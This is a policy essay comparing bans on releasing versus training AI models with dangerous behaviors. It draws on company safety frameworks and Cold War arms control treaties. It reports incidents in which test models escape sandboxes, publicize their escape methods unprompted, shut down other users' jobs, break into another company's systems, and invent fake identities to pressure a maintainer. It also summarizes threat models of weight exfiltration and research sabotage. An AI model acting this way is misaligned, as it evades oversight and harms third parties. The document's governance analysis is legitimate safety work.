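# Banning the release or banning the training of AI models with dangerous behaviors

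## What the two bans forbid and who can see a breach

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. As models have grown more capable, scientists and politicians have called for red lines, meaning limits on AI with no exceptions. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Some red lines restrict how people use AI, such as the European Union's ban on public social scoring. Others restrict what the model itself may do, even when a user asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, gives the example of a model helping with biological weapons.

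To turn a red line on model behavior into law, lawmakers have to choose which act to forbid. A release ban forbids developers from giving anyone outside their organization access to a model that shows a listed behavior. A training ban forbids making such a model, either from scratch or by adapting an existing one. Even if both bans list the same behavior, they can differ in who could notice a breach, because a model passes through several stages before it reaches the public.

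### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company published a good deal about the model's early history in its *System Card* (2026).

The developer first pretrains the model by running an enormous quantity of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers rent the chips, so a data center company may also take part.

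In post-training, which comes next, engineers train the model further on smaller, chosen datasets, rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. They alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. This stage needs less computing and more human labor. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to compare its models' answers and to look for weaknesses by attacking the models. It also saved snapshots of Mythos Preview along the way and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

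Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Storing them is risky because anyone with a copy can run the model, and a thief could retrain it to remove its safety measures, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

Anthropic opened an early version of the model to its own staff for real work on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. The staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first gave employees access. This internal use lasted at least six weeks before the public announcement. The same period lasted about six months for OpenAI's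 GPT-4.

Some outside pilot users also tried early versions. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. It did not release Mythos Preview more widely than that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in June 2026 the company put a related model, Fable 5, on general sale, including through an API, a paid connection through which customers send requests while the weights stay with the developer. Neither model reached the last possible stage, open weights, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

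Here is roughly what three kinds of outsider could observe along the way.

| Stage | A rival state | A regulator | A paying customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The size of a very large site, but not which model is training there | Building and pollution permits, plus whatever the developer reports | Nothing |
| Post-training | Almost nothing | What the developer reports | Nothing |
| Stored weights | Nothing, short of espionage | What the developer reports | Nothing |
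| Internal use | Nothing, short of espionage or a leak | Summaries and incident reports where a law requires them; whistleblowers | Nothing |
| Partner access | Leaks and loose talk | The same reports, plus partners it could question | The model's behavior, if the customer is a partner |
| Public API | The behavior of the version on sale, if it can buy access | The behavior of the version on sale | The behavior of the version on sale |
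| Open weights | The model itself | The model itself | The model itself |

### What each ban leaves lawful

A training ban applies to pretraining and post-training, and a release ban applies to partner access, the public API and open weights. A release ban permits storage and internal use. Under a training ban, both come after the breach, which is the training itself. The word "deployment" is best avoided here because it covers internal use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while some statutes limit it to outside access.

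A ban could list self-replication as a dangerous behavior. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends it as easier to define than most, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power might or might not count. The clause on self-replication could cover a model that, when given ordinary work on a networked computer, copies its own weights to another machine and starts running there without a person's approval.

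Under a release ban, a company may train a model that copies itself, even on purpose. It may keep the weights and use the model on its own code, even if the model copies itself across the company's servers every week. The company breaches the ban when the first outsider logs in. A pilot customer counts as an outsider, and so, read literally, does an independent safety tester, so the ban needs an exception for testers. The company may also retrain the model until it stops copying itself, then sell it.

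A company breaches a training ban as soon as it makes weights that produce the behavior, even if no one has observed it. The ban also covers a hobbyist who adapts a lawful open-weight model until it replicates. A company may still build very large models, make them expert at running computer networks, and sell them, provided the models do not copy themselves under the stated conditions. A training ban alone does not cover a firm that hosts a forbidden model that someone else made or that existed before the rule took effect.

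### Behavior, capability and safeguards

The phrase "when given ordinary work" matters a great deal in that clause. A behavior is what a model does under stated conditions. A capability is what it could do if someone pushed it. One of the incidents that Anthropic reported contains both. Testers put an early version of Mythos Preview on a sealed-off computer, and a simulated user told it to break out and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, which showed a capability. Then, although nobody had asked for this, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. That was a behavior. (It was not self-replication: the weights sat on a separate, better protected system, and the model did not show in this test that it could reach them.)

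A rule against the capability would cover most models that are very good at cybersecurity, including well-behaved ones. A rule against the behavior would not cover a model that does the forbidden thing only when asked, unless the rule's stated conditions include such requests. Much of the drafting is choosing those conditions.

Safeguards complicate the matter further because the same weights can give a customer quite different results depending on which safeguards the developer adds. Anthropic calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two configurations of one model. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5, which only chosen partners can use, lacks some of these safeguards. In Anthropic's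 own cyberattack tests, which did not include attempts to get around the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic says the same model has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world when its cyber safeguards are off.

Other safeguards are trained into the weights. Developers normally use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and they often keep a helpful-only version that complies with everything. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that an employee using a tool built on such a version could have access to many capabilities that are unavailable in the public version.

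Suppose the listed behavior is carrying out a cyberattack on request. A release ban based on what the customer receives would probably permit Fable 5 and forbid partner access to Mythos 5. A training ban can hardly treat them differently, since both come from the same training. A regulator who bought access to Fable 5 and tested it would learn how the filtered product behaves, but little about the underlying weights. Even that finding could go out of date if someone found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

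### Why release shows and training mostly does not

Once a model is on sale, evidence about its behavior accumulates whether or not the developer cooperates, because users complain, researchers run experiments, competitors look for faults and journalists report on it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose, so a regulator cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or what they are used for.

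Their comparison of external and internal deployment covers safeguards, permissions and version changes as well as visibility. Customers get a model with refusal training and content filters, through a logged connection with narrow permissions. Its versions stay fairly stable because other businesses depend on them. Inside the company, the model may have fewer safeguards, permission to run code and start training runs, and users who can rewrite its standing instructions. It may also change continuously, without version numbers. This matters for a ban on behavior because results from testing the product on sale may not apply to the system that the company's own staff use.

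Even after a model is released, outsiders can't see how its developer uses it internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately count a model as internally deployed whenever it does sensitive work such as AI research or the upkeep of core systems, even if customers can also buy it. They propose that developers disclose information outsiders generally lack, such as whether models work without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access.

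Many AI rules apply only once a model is released. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation, which assumes that development finishes before deployment starts, that the risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions fit poorly when a model is already writing code for its developer, and perhaps helping to train the next model, months before anyone can buy it. A regulator may also need facts about training and use to show that a developer falls under its authority, but it can demand those facts only once it has that authority. Other industries avoid this problem by starting oversight earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. California and New York have begun to require some reporting on internal use, but most duties still begin at release.

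I would not draw the line as sharply as "signals" on one side and "none" on the other.

The contrast is one of degree, as the history of Mythos Preview shows. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the model's existence after staff had been using it for a month. Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The company confirmed that early-access customers were already testing the model. If the model had shown a listed behavior, that testing would have breached a release ban, and the public would have found out through a badly configured website. Outsiders can see little when a developer gives a handful of customers private access. Each added customer brings more people who might talk, so a release ban gets easier to enforce as a developer sells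 more widely.

Very large training sites, by contrast, are hard to hide, if only because of their cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images, company disclosures and chip data to estimate the size of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 170 megawatts, with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The group also often cannot tell who is using a given site.

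A satellite image of a data center also can't show how a model behaves. The same building could be used to train a forbidden model, train a harmless one, or answer customers' questions. Adapting an existing model may not even require a large site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, excluding pretraining. A state relying on satellite images might therefore notice the training run that produced a lawful model but miss the much smaller fine-tuning run that made the model unlawful.

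## Deciding whether the danger begins before release

The drafters of a ban first have to work out when the listed behavior starts to do harm. A release ban is enough if the behavior can hurt people only after outsiders get hold of the model, but it comes too late if the behavior can hurt people while the model is still inside the company.

### Theft, insiders and the model itself

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that models can cause harm before release. At the time, the leading companies' safety policies concentrated on tests shortly before release. METR compared these to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. But governments require strong security for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology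 long before anyone uses them, because merely having them puts the public at risk. METR thinks powerful AI models need the same early security.

One reason a model may be dangerous before release is that someone could steal it, even if the company never sells it. A criminal or a foreign government might take the weights, or take the company's algorithmic secrets and train a similar model. Testing before release does little about either kind of theft, since the weights may have been on the company's servers for months by then.

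Some employees might also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubts that the public wants a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. If staff start using a model before the company tests it, the test can't prevent anything they have already done. METR also objects to the secrecy because it leaves the public unprepared. For example, people who don't know that a company has a photorealistic image generator have no reason to start distrusting photographs.

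Harm could also occur without anyone intending it. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. METR gives the examples of an agent sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights off the company's hardware, and persuading or coercing people to support it. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

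When METR wrote this, it was mostly a forecast. Something close to it happened in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model, so a release ban would not have applied. The testers had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full hacking ability, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would behave in ordinary work. But it shows that a model can damage another company's systems before anyone outside the developer has access to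 it.

METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end misuse by customers by taking a model off its API, and misuse by staff by telling them to stop using it. If it stops training, the existing weights can still be stolen. This comparison holds for models sold through an API but not for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released, whereas a developer could in principle delete weights that no one has stolen.

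METR recommends that developers test earlier, forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure their weights, monitor internal use, tell the public more, and protect whistleblowers. It comes closest to calling for a training ban when it says developers should avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle. Its other recommendations would let training go ahead under supervision.

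### Unreleased models that speed up research

A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor faster. Even if the model behaves perfectly, this brings both benefits and dangerous capabilities sooner, and everyone else has less time to prepare for the dangers. The effect could compound if each model shortens the wait for the next.

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks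 into one score.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of handling the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

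It is harder to tell how much of this comes from AI. METR guesses that most of it does, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models. Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust, though they can dispute the 1.9.

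If the estimate is right, AI must be helping the researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.) Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. Call their old contributions to the growth rate *c* and *s*. If *c* stays the same while total growth doubles, software progress must speed up by a factor *k*, where

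*c* + *ks* = 2(*c* + *s*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

If larger runs accounted for between a third and a half of the old growth, *k* is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Better software requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labor when computing power stays fixed. Software progress two to three times as fast would then need four to nine times as much labor. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the equal weighting is only an assumption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers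 were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

A regulator who tested only released models might have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise steady pace. The trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

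Faster AI research is not yet a catastrophe, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A release ban cannot slow research that a developer speeds up with its own unreleased models, and it might even give that research chips that would otherwise have served customers. A training ban would affect such research only if the forbidden behaviors included skilled AI research, which would outlaw many of the best coding models. Some proposals therefore restrict how models are used instead, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

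### The case for waiting until release

Many kinds of misuse become likely only when a model has many users. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to help make a weapon. A developer with 5,000 employees would have about a one-in-200 chance of employing such a person, while a service with 500 million users would have about 500 of them. The developer also vets its employees and can monitor what they do. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by API customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and considers such testing probably necessary. This estimate is less reassuring about theft, because someone who tries to steal a model's weights is not a random member of the public. An insider may also have a version without safeguards and the skill to use it.

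A release ban also lets researchers study models with dangerous behaviors, which are the ones that most need study. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company chose to carry out smaller training runs before resuming its largest planned one, to see how the models behave and whether its safeguards work. Some of those smaller models may misbehave. Safety researchers elsewhere deliberately train models to misbehave so they can practice detecting and removing the behavior. A training ban without a research exception would outlaw this work. It would also give developers a reason not to look too hard for dangerous behaviors, since finding one would prove they had broken the ban.

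Either ban could also weaken defenses against cyberattacks. OpenAI argues that there is now a brief "defender's window" in which AI can find and repair security flaws before attackers have comparable tools, and that governments should help defenders get advanced models. A country that gave up training such models while a rival continued would lose that chance. This is a stronger objection to a training ban than to a release ban, but it applies to both. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside software maintainers, which a release ban with no exception for defenders would have prevented.

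A training ban may also prohibit more than its drafters intend. If the listed behavior is something a model does unprompted, a developer can often hope to train it away and keep the model's other abilities. But if the behavior is answering a request, such as a question about a pathogen, the harmful answer may draw on the same knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine. The developer can teach the model to refuse, but a rule that also covers the version without refusals comes close to forbidding the knowledge.

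Much of this dispute depends on how well developers can guard their weights and supervise their models. If they do both well, most of the remaining danger arises at release. In response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model above a certain capability. (Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.) The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A rich company can afford that, but OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of this work only after its models had broken into another company,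 which weakens the case for leaving the matter to developers.

### Develop, deploy, release, use

Existing red lines and company policies differ in the acts they restrict. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety initiated, refers generally to prohibitions on "development, deployment, and use". Its examples, none of which the campaign endorses, are more selective in the acts they prohibit.

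An earlier model for such lists is the 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It mostly leaves open whether a ban should apply to training or to release. Under the statement, for instance, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Read strictly, that rule covers a model on a developer's own servers, but it doesn't specify what a person must not do, so a prosecutor would not know whom to charge or from what date.

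At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. Each company chooses its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, most of which define dangerous capability levels against which the company checks test results.

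Meta and OpenAI have both written policies with two levels of severity. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* barred the company from releasing a model at the "high" level, and required it to stop development at the "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers risks from development, deployment and use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) instead sets critical capability levels for each type of risk and requires a safety review before external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires a review for large-scale internal use.

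| Text | Behavior or level of risk | Act it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Undisclosed impersonation of a human | Use and deployment |
| | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Deployment |
| | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | "Uncontrolled release" |
| | Self-replication without authorization | Development and deployment |
| | A system that people cannot shut down at once | Development |
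| Seoul commitments | Risk that the company cannot bring below its threshold | Development or deployment |
| Meta's earlier framework | High | Release |
| | Critical, if the company cannot reduce the risk | Further development |
| OpenAI's framework | High | Deployment without sufficient safeguards |
| | Critical | Development without sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Critical capability levels | External launch without a safety review |
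| | The same, for AI research | Large-scale internal use without a safety review |

Meta's earlier policy halted release at one risk level and development at a higher one. OpenAI's policy has the same two steps, but neither is a prohibition. An internal group of safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the upper step. On August 7 it determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical hacking ability. Partly because of this and partly because of the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it put its largest planned run on hold. Many workloads involving Astra stayed paused until engineers could move them into better isolated environments, while others continued under the stricter rules. OpenAI's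 *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and described the stronger safeguards it would use for release.

The policy did affect training, which counts in its favor. But it led to a delay and a guarded release, whereas a training ban would have required OpenAI to stop for good or remove the ability. OpenAI also set the threshold, decided when the model had reached it, and judged its own remedy.

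OpenAI has since moved its checkpoints earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These measures are close to what METR asked for in January 2025, and they are still voluntary.

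### Sorting four behaviors by their earliest harm

A drafter can apply this analysis to one behavior at a time. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* briefly defines the four behaviors used here: failing to disclose that it is an AI, helping malicious people develop weapons of mass destruction, copying itself autonomously, and entering computer systems without authorization.

| Behavior | Earliest stage at which it can do harm | What a release ban would reach | What a training ban would reach |
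|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed impersonation | Usually partner access | Nearly all of it | All of it, along with much harmless writing |
| Weapons assistance | Stored weights, through theft, or internal use | Misuse by customers, but not by thieves or insiders | All of it, along with much useful biology and chemistry |
| Self-replication | Post-training | Very little | All of it |
| Cyberattack | Post-training | Attacks by customers | Attacks by customers, insiders, thieves and the model itself |

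Impersonation only works on someone who doesn't know that the other party is a machine. A developer's staff do know, so the harm normally starts when the model meets outsiders, which can happen during testing. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A release ban could cover most such cases if it counted anyone who exchanges messages with the model as an outsider with access, whether or not that person knows it is a model. A training ban would be poorly suited to impersonation, because a model that can write a convincing letter or a character in a novel can also pose as a person, and a developer can add a disclosure after training. The *Global Call* classes impersonation as a use of AI,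 while the World Economic Forum treats it as a behavior. The classification matters because the Forum expects rules on use to work mainly through penalties afterwards, and rules on behavior to work partly through design requirements in advance.

Weapons assistance causes harm only if someone asks for help and acts on it. That person could be an employee or someone who has stolen the model, so harm is possible before release, but release multiplies the number of people who might try. For most crimes, that would be enough reason to prefer a release ban. But a single successful biological weapon could kill a great many people, so even a handful of insiders and thieves matters. A release ban combined with strict security for the weights and controls on staff access would address much of this risk and still leave the model available for medical research. A training ban would make sense mainly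 if no developer could keep its weights from a determined state. It would also face a difficulty the Forum points out, which is that whether advice helps depends on what the user intends and already knows.

A self-replicating model can be dangerous before it has any customers. It needs only access to its own weights and to computers that can run them, and a developer's network may provide both during post-training. Selling the model through an API adds relatively little danger because the weights stay where they were, although customers may give the model access to more computers. A release ban would therefore come after most of the danger had begun, which makes self-replication the clearest case for a training ban. However, a model could copy itself during the same training run that first gives it the tendency to do so. Enforcement after the first copy might be too late, so the ban would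 have to work by making developers take precautions before training.

Cyberattacks by AI models fall into two kinds. Attacks that a user requests resemble weapons assistance, and a release ban would stop most of them. But a model that breaks into systems without instructions can do so as soon as training gives it tools and a network connection. OpenAI had already classed reinforcement learning of its frontier models among its riskiest work for this reason. A drafter would do better to write two clauses: a release ban for attacks on request, with an exception for defenders, and a training ban for attacks that nobody requested. The *Global Call*'s example forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. That would not cover break-ins by unreleased models, such as the one at Hugging Face that OpenAI was explaining eleven months after the *Global Call*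 was published.

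## Which stage arms control treaties chose to ban

The diplomats who wrote the Cold War's arms control treaties faced a similar choice. Engineers design and test a weapon, a factory produces it, and an army stores it and then deploys it, or puts it where it is ready for use. A treaty can forbid any of these stages. The early stages are usually harder to see from outside, so banning them tends to require inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states make few arms control agreements mainly because they cannot agree on inspections that are both thorough enough and safe enough.

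| Treaty | What it restricted | How the parties checked | What stayed lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments | Underground tests and weapon design |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Missiles in storage |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Developing, testing and deploying most kinds of missile defense | Satellites | Laboratory research |
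| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections | Defensive research |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Having, producing or flight-testing land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and resident inspectors | Similar missiles with longer ranges |

### Explosions and launchers

The 1963 treaty banned the nuclear tests that other countries could most easily detect. The negotiators also discussed underground tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, both sides accepted such visits in principle but disagreed about how many to allow. The Soviet government regarded compulsory visits as espionage. The treaty left out underground tests, and weapon designers kept working.

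A commentator in The New York Review of Books argued that the Partial Test Ban Treaty led the United States to greatly speed up its underground testing, because a government that wants a treaty accepted may have to promise critics that it will do everything the treaty still allows. A ban on releasing dangerous AI models could similarly speed up work on unreleased ones if a government won over the ban's opponents by funding that work.

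In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile numbers, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviets refused the inspectors, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants either. Over the next few years, spy satellites became good enough to replace inspectors. The satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not count missiles, so the negotiators of SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the two countries, limited silos and submarines instead.

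The *Interim Agreement* (1972, Federation of American Scientists copy) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern missile submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. A release ban could similarly forbid developers to block outside testers' accounts or conceal which version of a model they are selling.

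The agreement set no limit on missiles in storage. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article critical of the later SALT II treaty, says that a satellite cannot see through the roof of a missile plant, and that the Soviets often moved missiles out at night in random batches. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, writes that analysts could detect raw materials arriving at a plant and workers changing shifts, but could not know what the plant made without seeing the product leave or having someone inside. Analysts looking at satellite pictures of an AI data center have much the same difficulty.

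Counting launchers still made sense, since a missile is of little use without one, but it left gaps. The United States had wanted to ban mobile launchers but dropped the demand to get an agreement. Some Soviet missiles left their silos intact when they took off, so crews might have reloaded the silos from storage. Counting launchers also didn't show how many warheads each missile carried. SALT II, negotiated later in the 1970s, dealt with this by counting certain missiles as carrying the most warheads anyone had seen them carry in a test.

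The rule made inspection unnecessary, but it overstated warhead numbers. Lowenthal calculates that 550 American Minuteman III missiles, which reportedly carried three warheads each, would count as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650 because the Americans had once tested the missile with seven. He adds that a strict rule gives each side a reason to load every missile fully, since it will count as full anyway. An AI ban could treat a model as still doing anything it has done in a test, regardless of safeguards the developer adds later. That would be easier to check than the model's actual configuration, but it would also remove much of the incentive to add safeguards.

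### "Develop, test, or deploy"

The ABM Treaty restricted anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if either built a good defense, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. They allowed each other a few fixed defenses on land, but in Article V they promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

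The ABM Treaty's ban on development took effect at a later stage than its wording suggests, since the word "develop", read literally, includes laboratory work. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that the ban applied only once a system or component moved from the laboratory to field testing, because neither country could verify what the other did inside its laboratories. Some Americans thought the treaty allowed even more, and the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* mentions testimony suggesting that development was permissible right up to deployment.

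A second dispute over Article V, about which technologies it covered, began in 1985. President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to research missile defenses, including weapons in space. On October 6 of that year, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defenses based on "new physical concepts".

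*The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) describes the legal argument. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, took this to mean that Article V covered only systems made of those parts. In his view, systems that worked in some other way fell under a separate statement, which required the two countries to discuss limits before deploying them but did not ban testing.

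Harbour replies that the phrase only describes what such systems consisted of in 1972. The separate statement also refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which would make no sense if "ABM systems" covered only the old technology. This seems to me the better argument. In *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, De Tar (1988) also examined the negotiating record and the Senate's debates, and likewise concluded that the parties had meant to cover future systems.

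The administration soon partly retreated. On October 14, Secretary of State George Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said the program would keep to the old one. Congress then refused to pay for tests that the old reading forbade. Throughout the dispute, supporters of both readings agreed that laboratory research was lawful. In 1985 the Soviet government proposed a ban on "space-strike arms" that would have included research, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists.

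Article V offers two lessons for drafting a training ban. If the ban forbids "development" without saying which act begins it, lawyers will probably decide that it begins with the first act outsiders can observe, which for an AI model may be its release. If the ban defines an AI model by listing today's methods, a developer with a new method can argue, as McFarlane did, that the ban doesn't cover it.

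The ban on field testing did have some force. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* reports that a Pentagon review in July 2001 found that planned tests could violate the treaty. Officials promised to postpone or change any test that would. In December, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. It preferred to withdraw openly rather than violate the treaty, perhaps partly because others would have seen the tests.

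### Inspectors at the factory gate

By the 1980s the superpowers also wanted to get rid of intermediate-range missiles. These sat on trucks and could move at night, so satellites could not keep track of them and a limit on launchers would not have been enough. The INF Treaty banned the whole class, including production. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

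The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Then officials thought about what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, such as stealth technology and radar. Some of them called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections.

The compromise was to watch one factory in each country from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of the other's plant, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. On July 2, 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and 21 Soviets arrived at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

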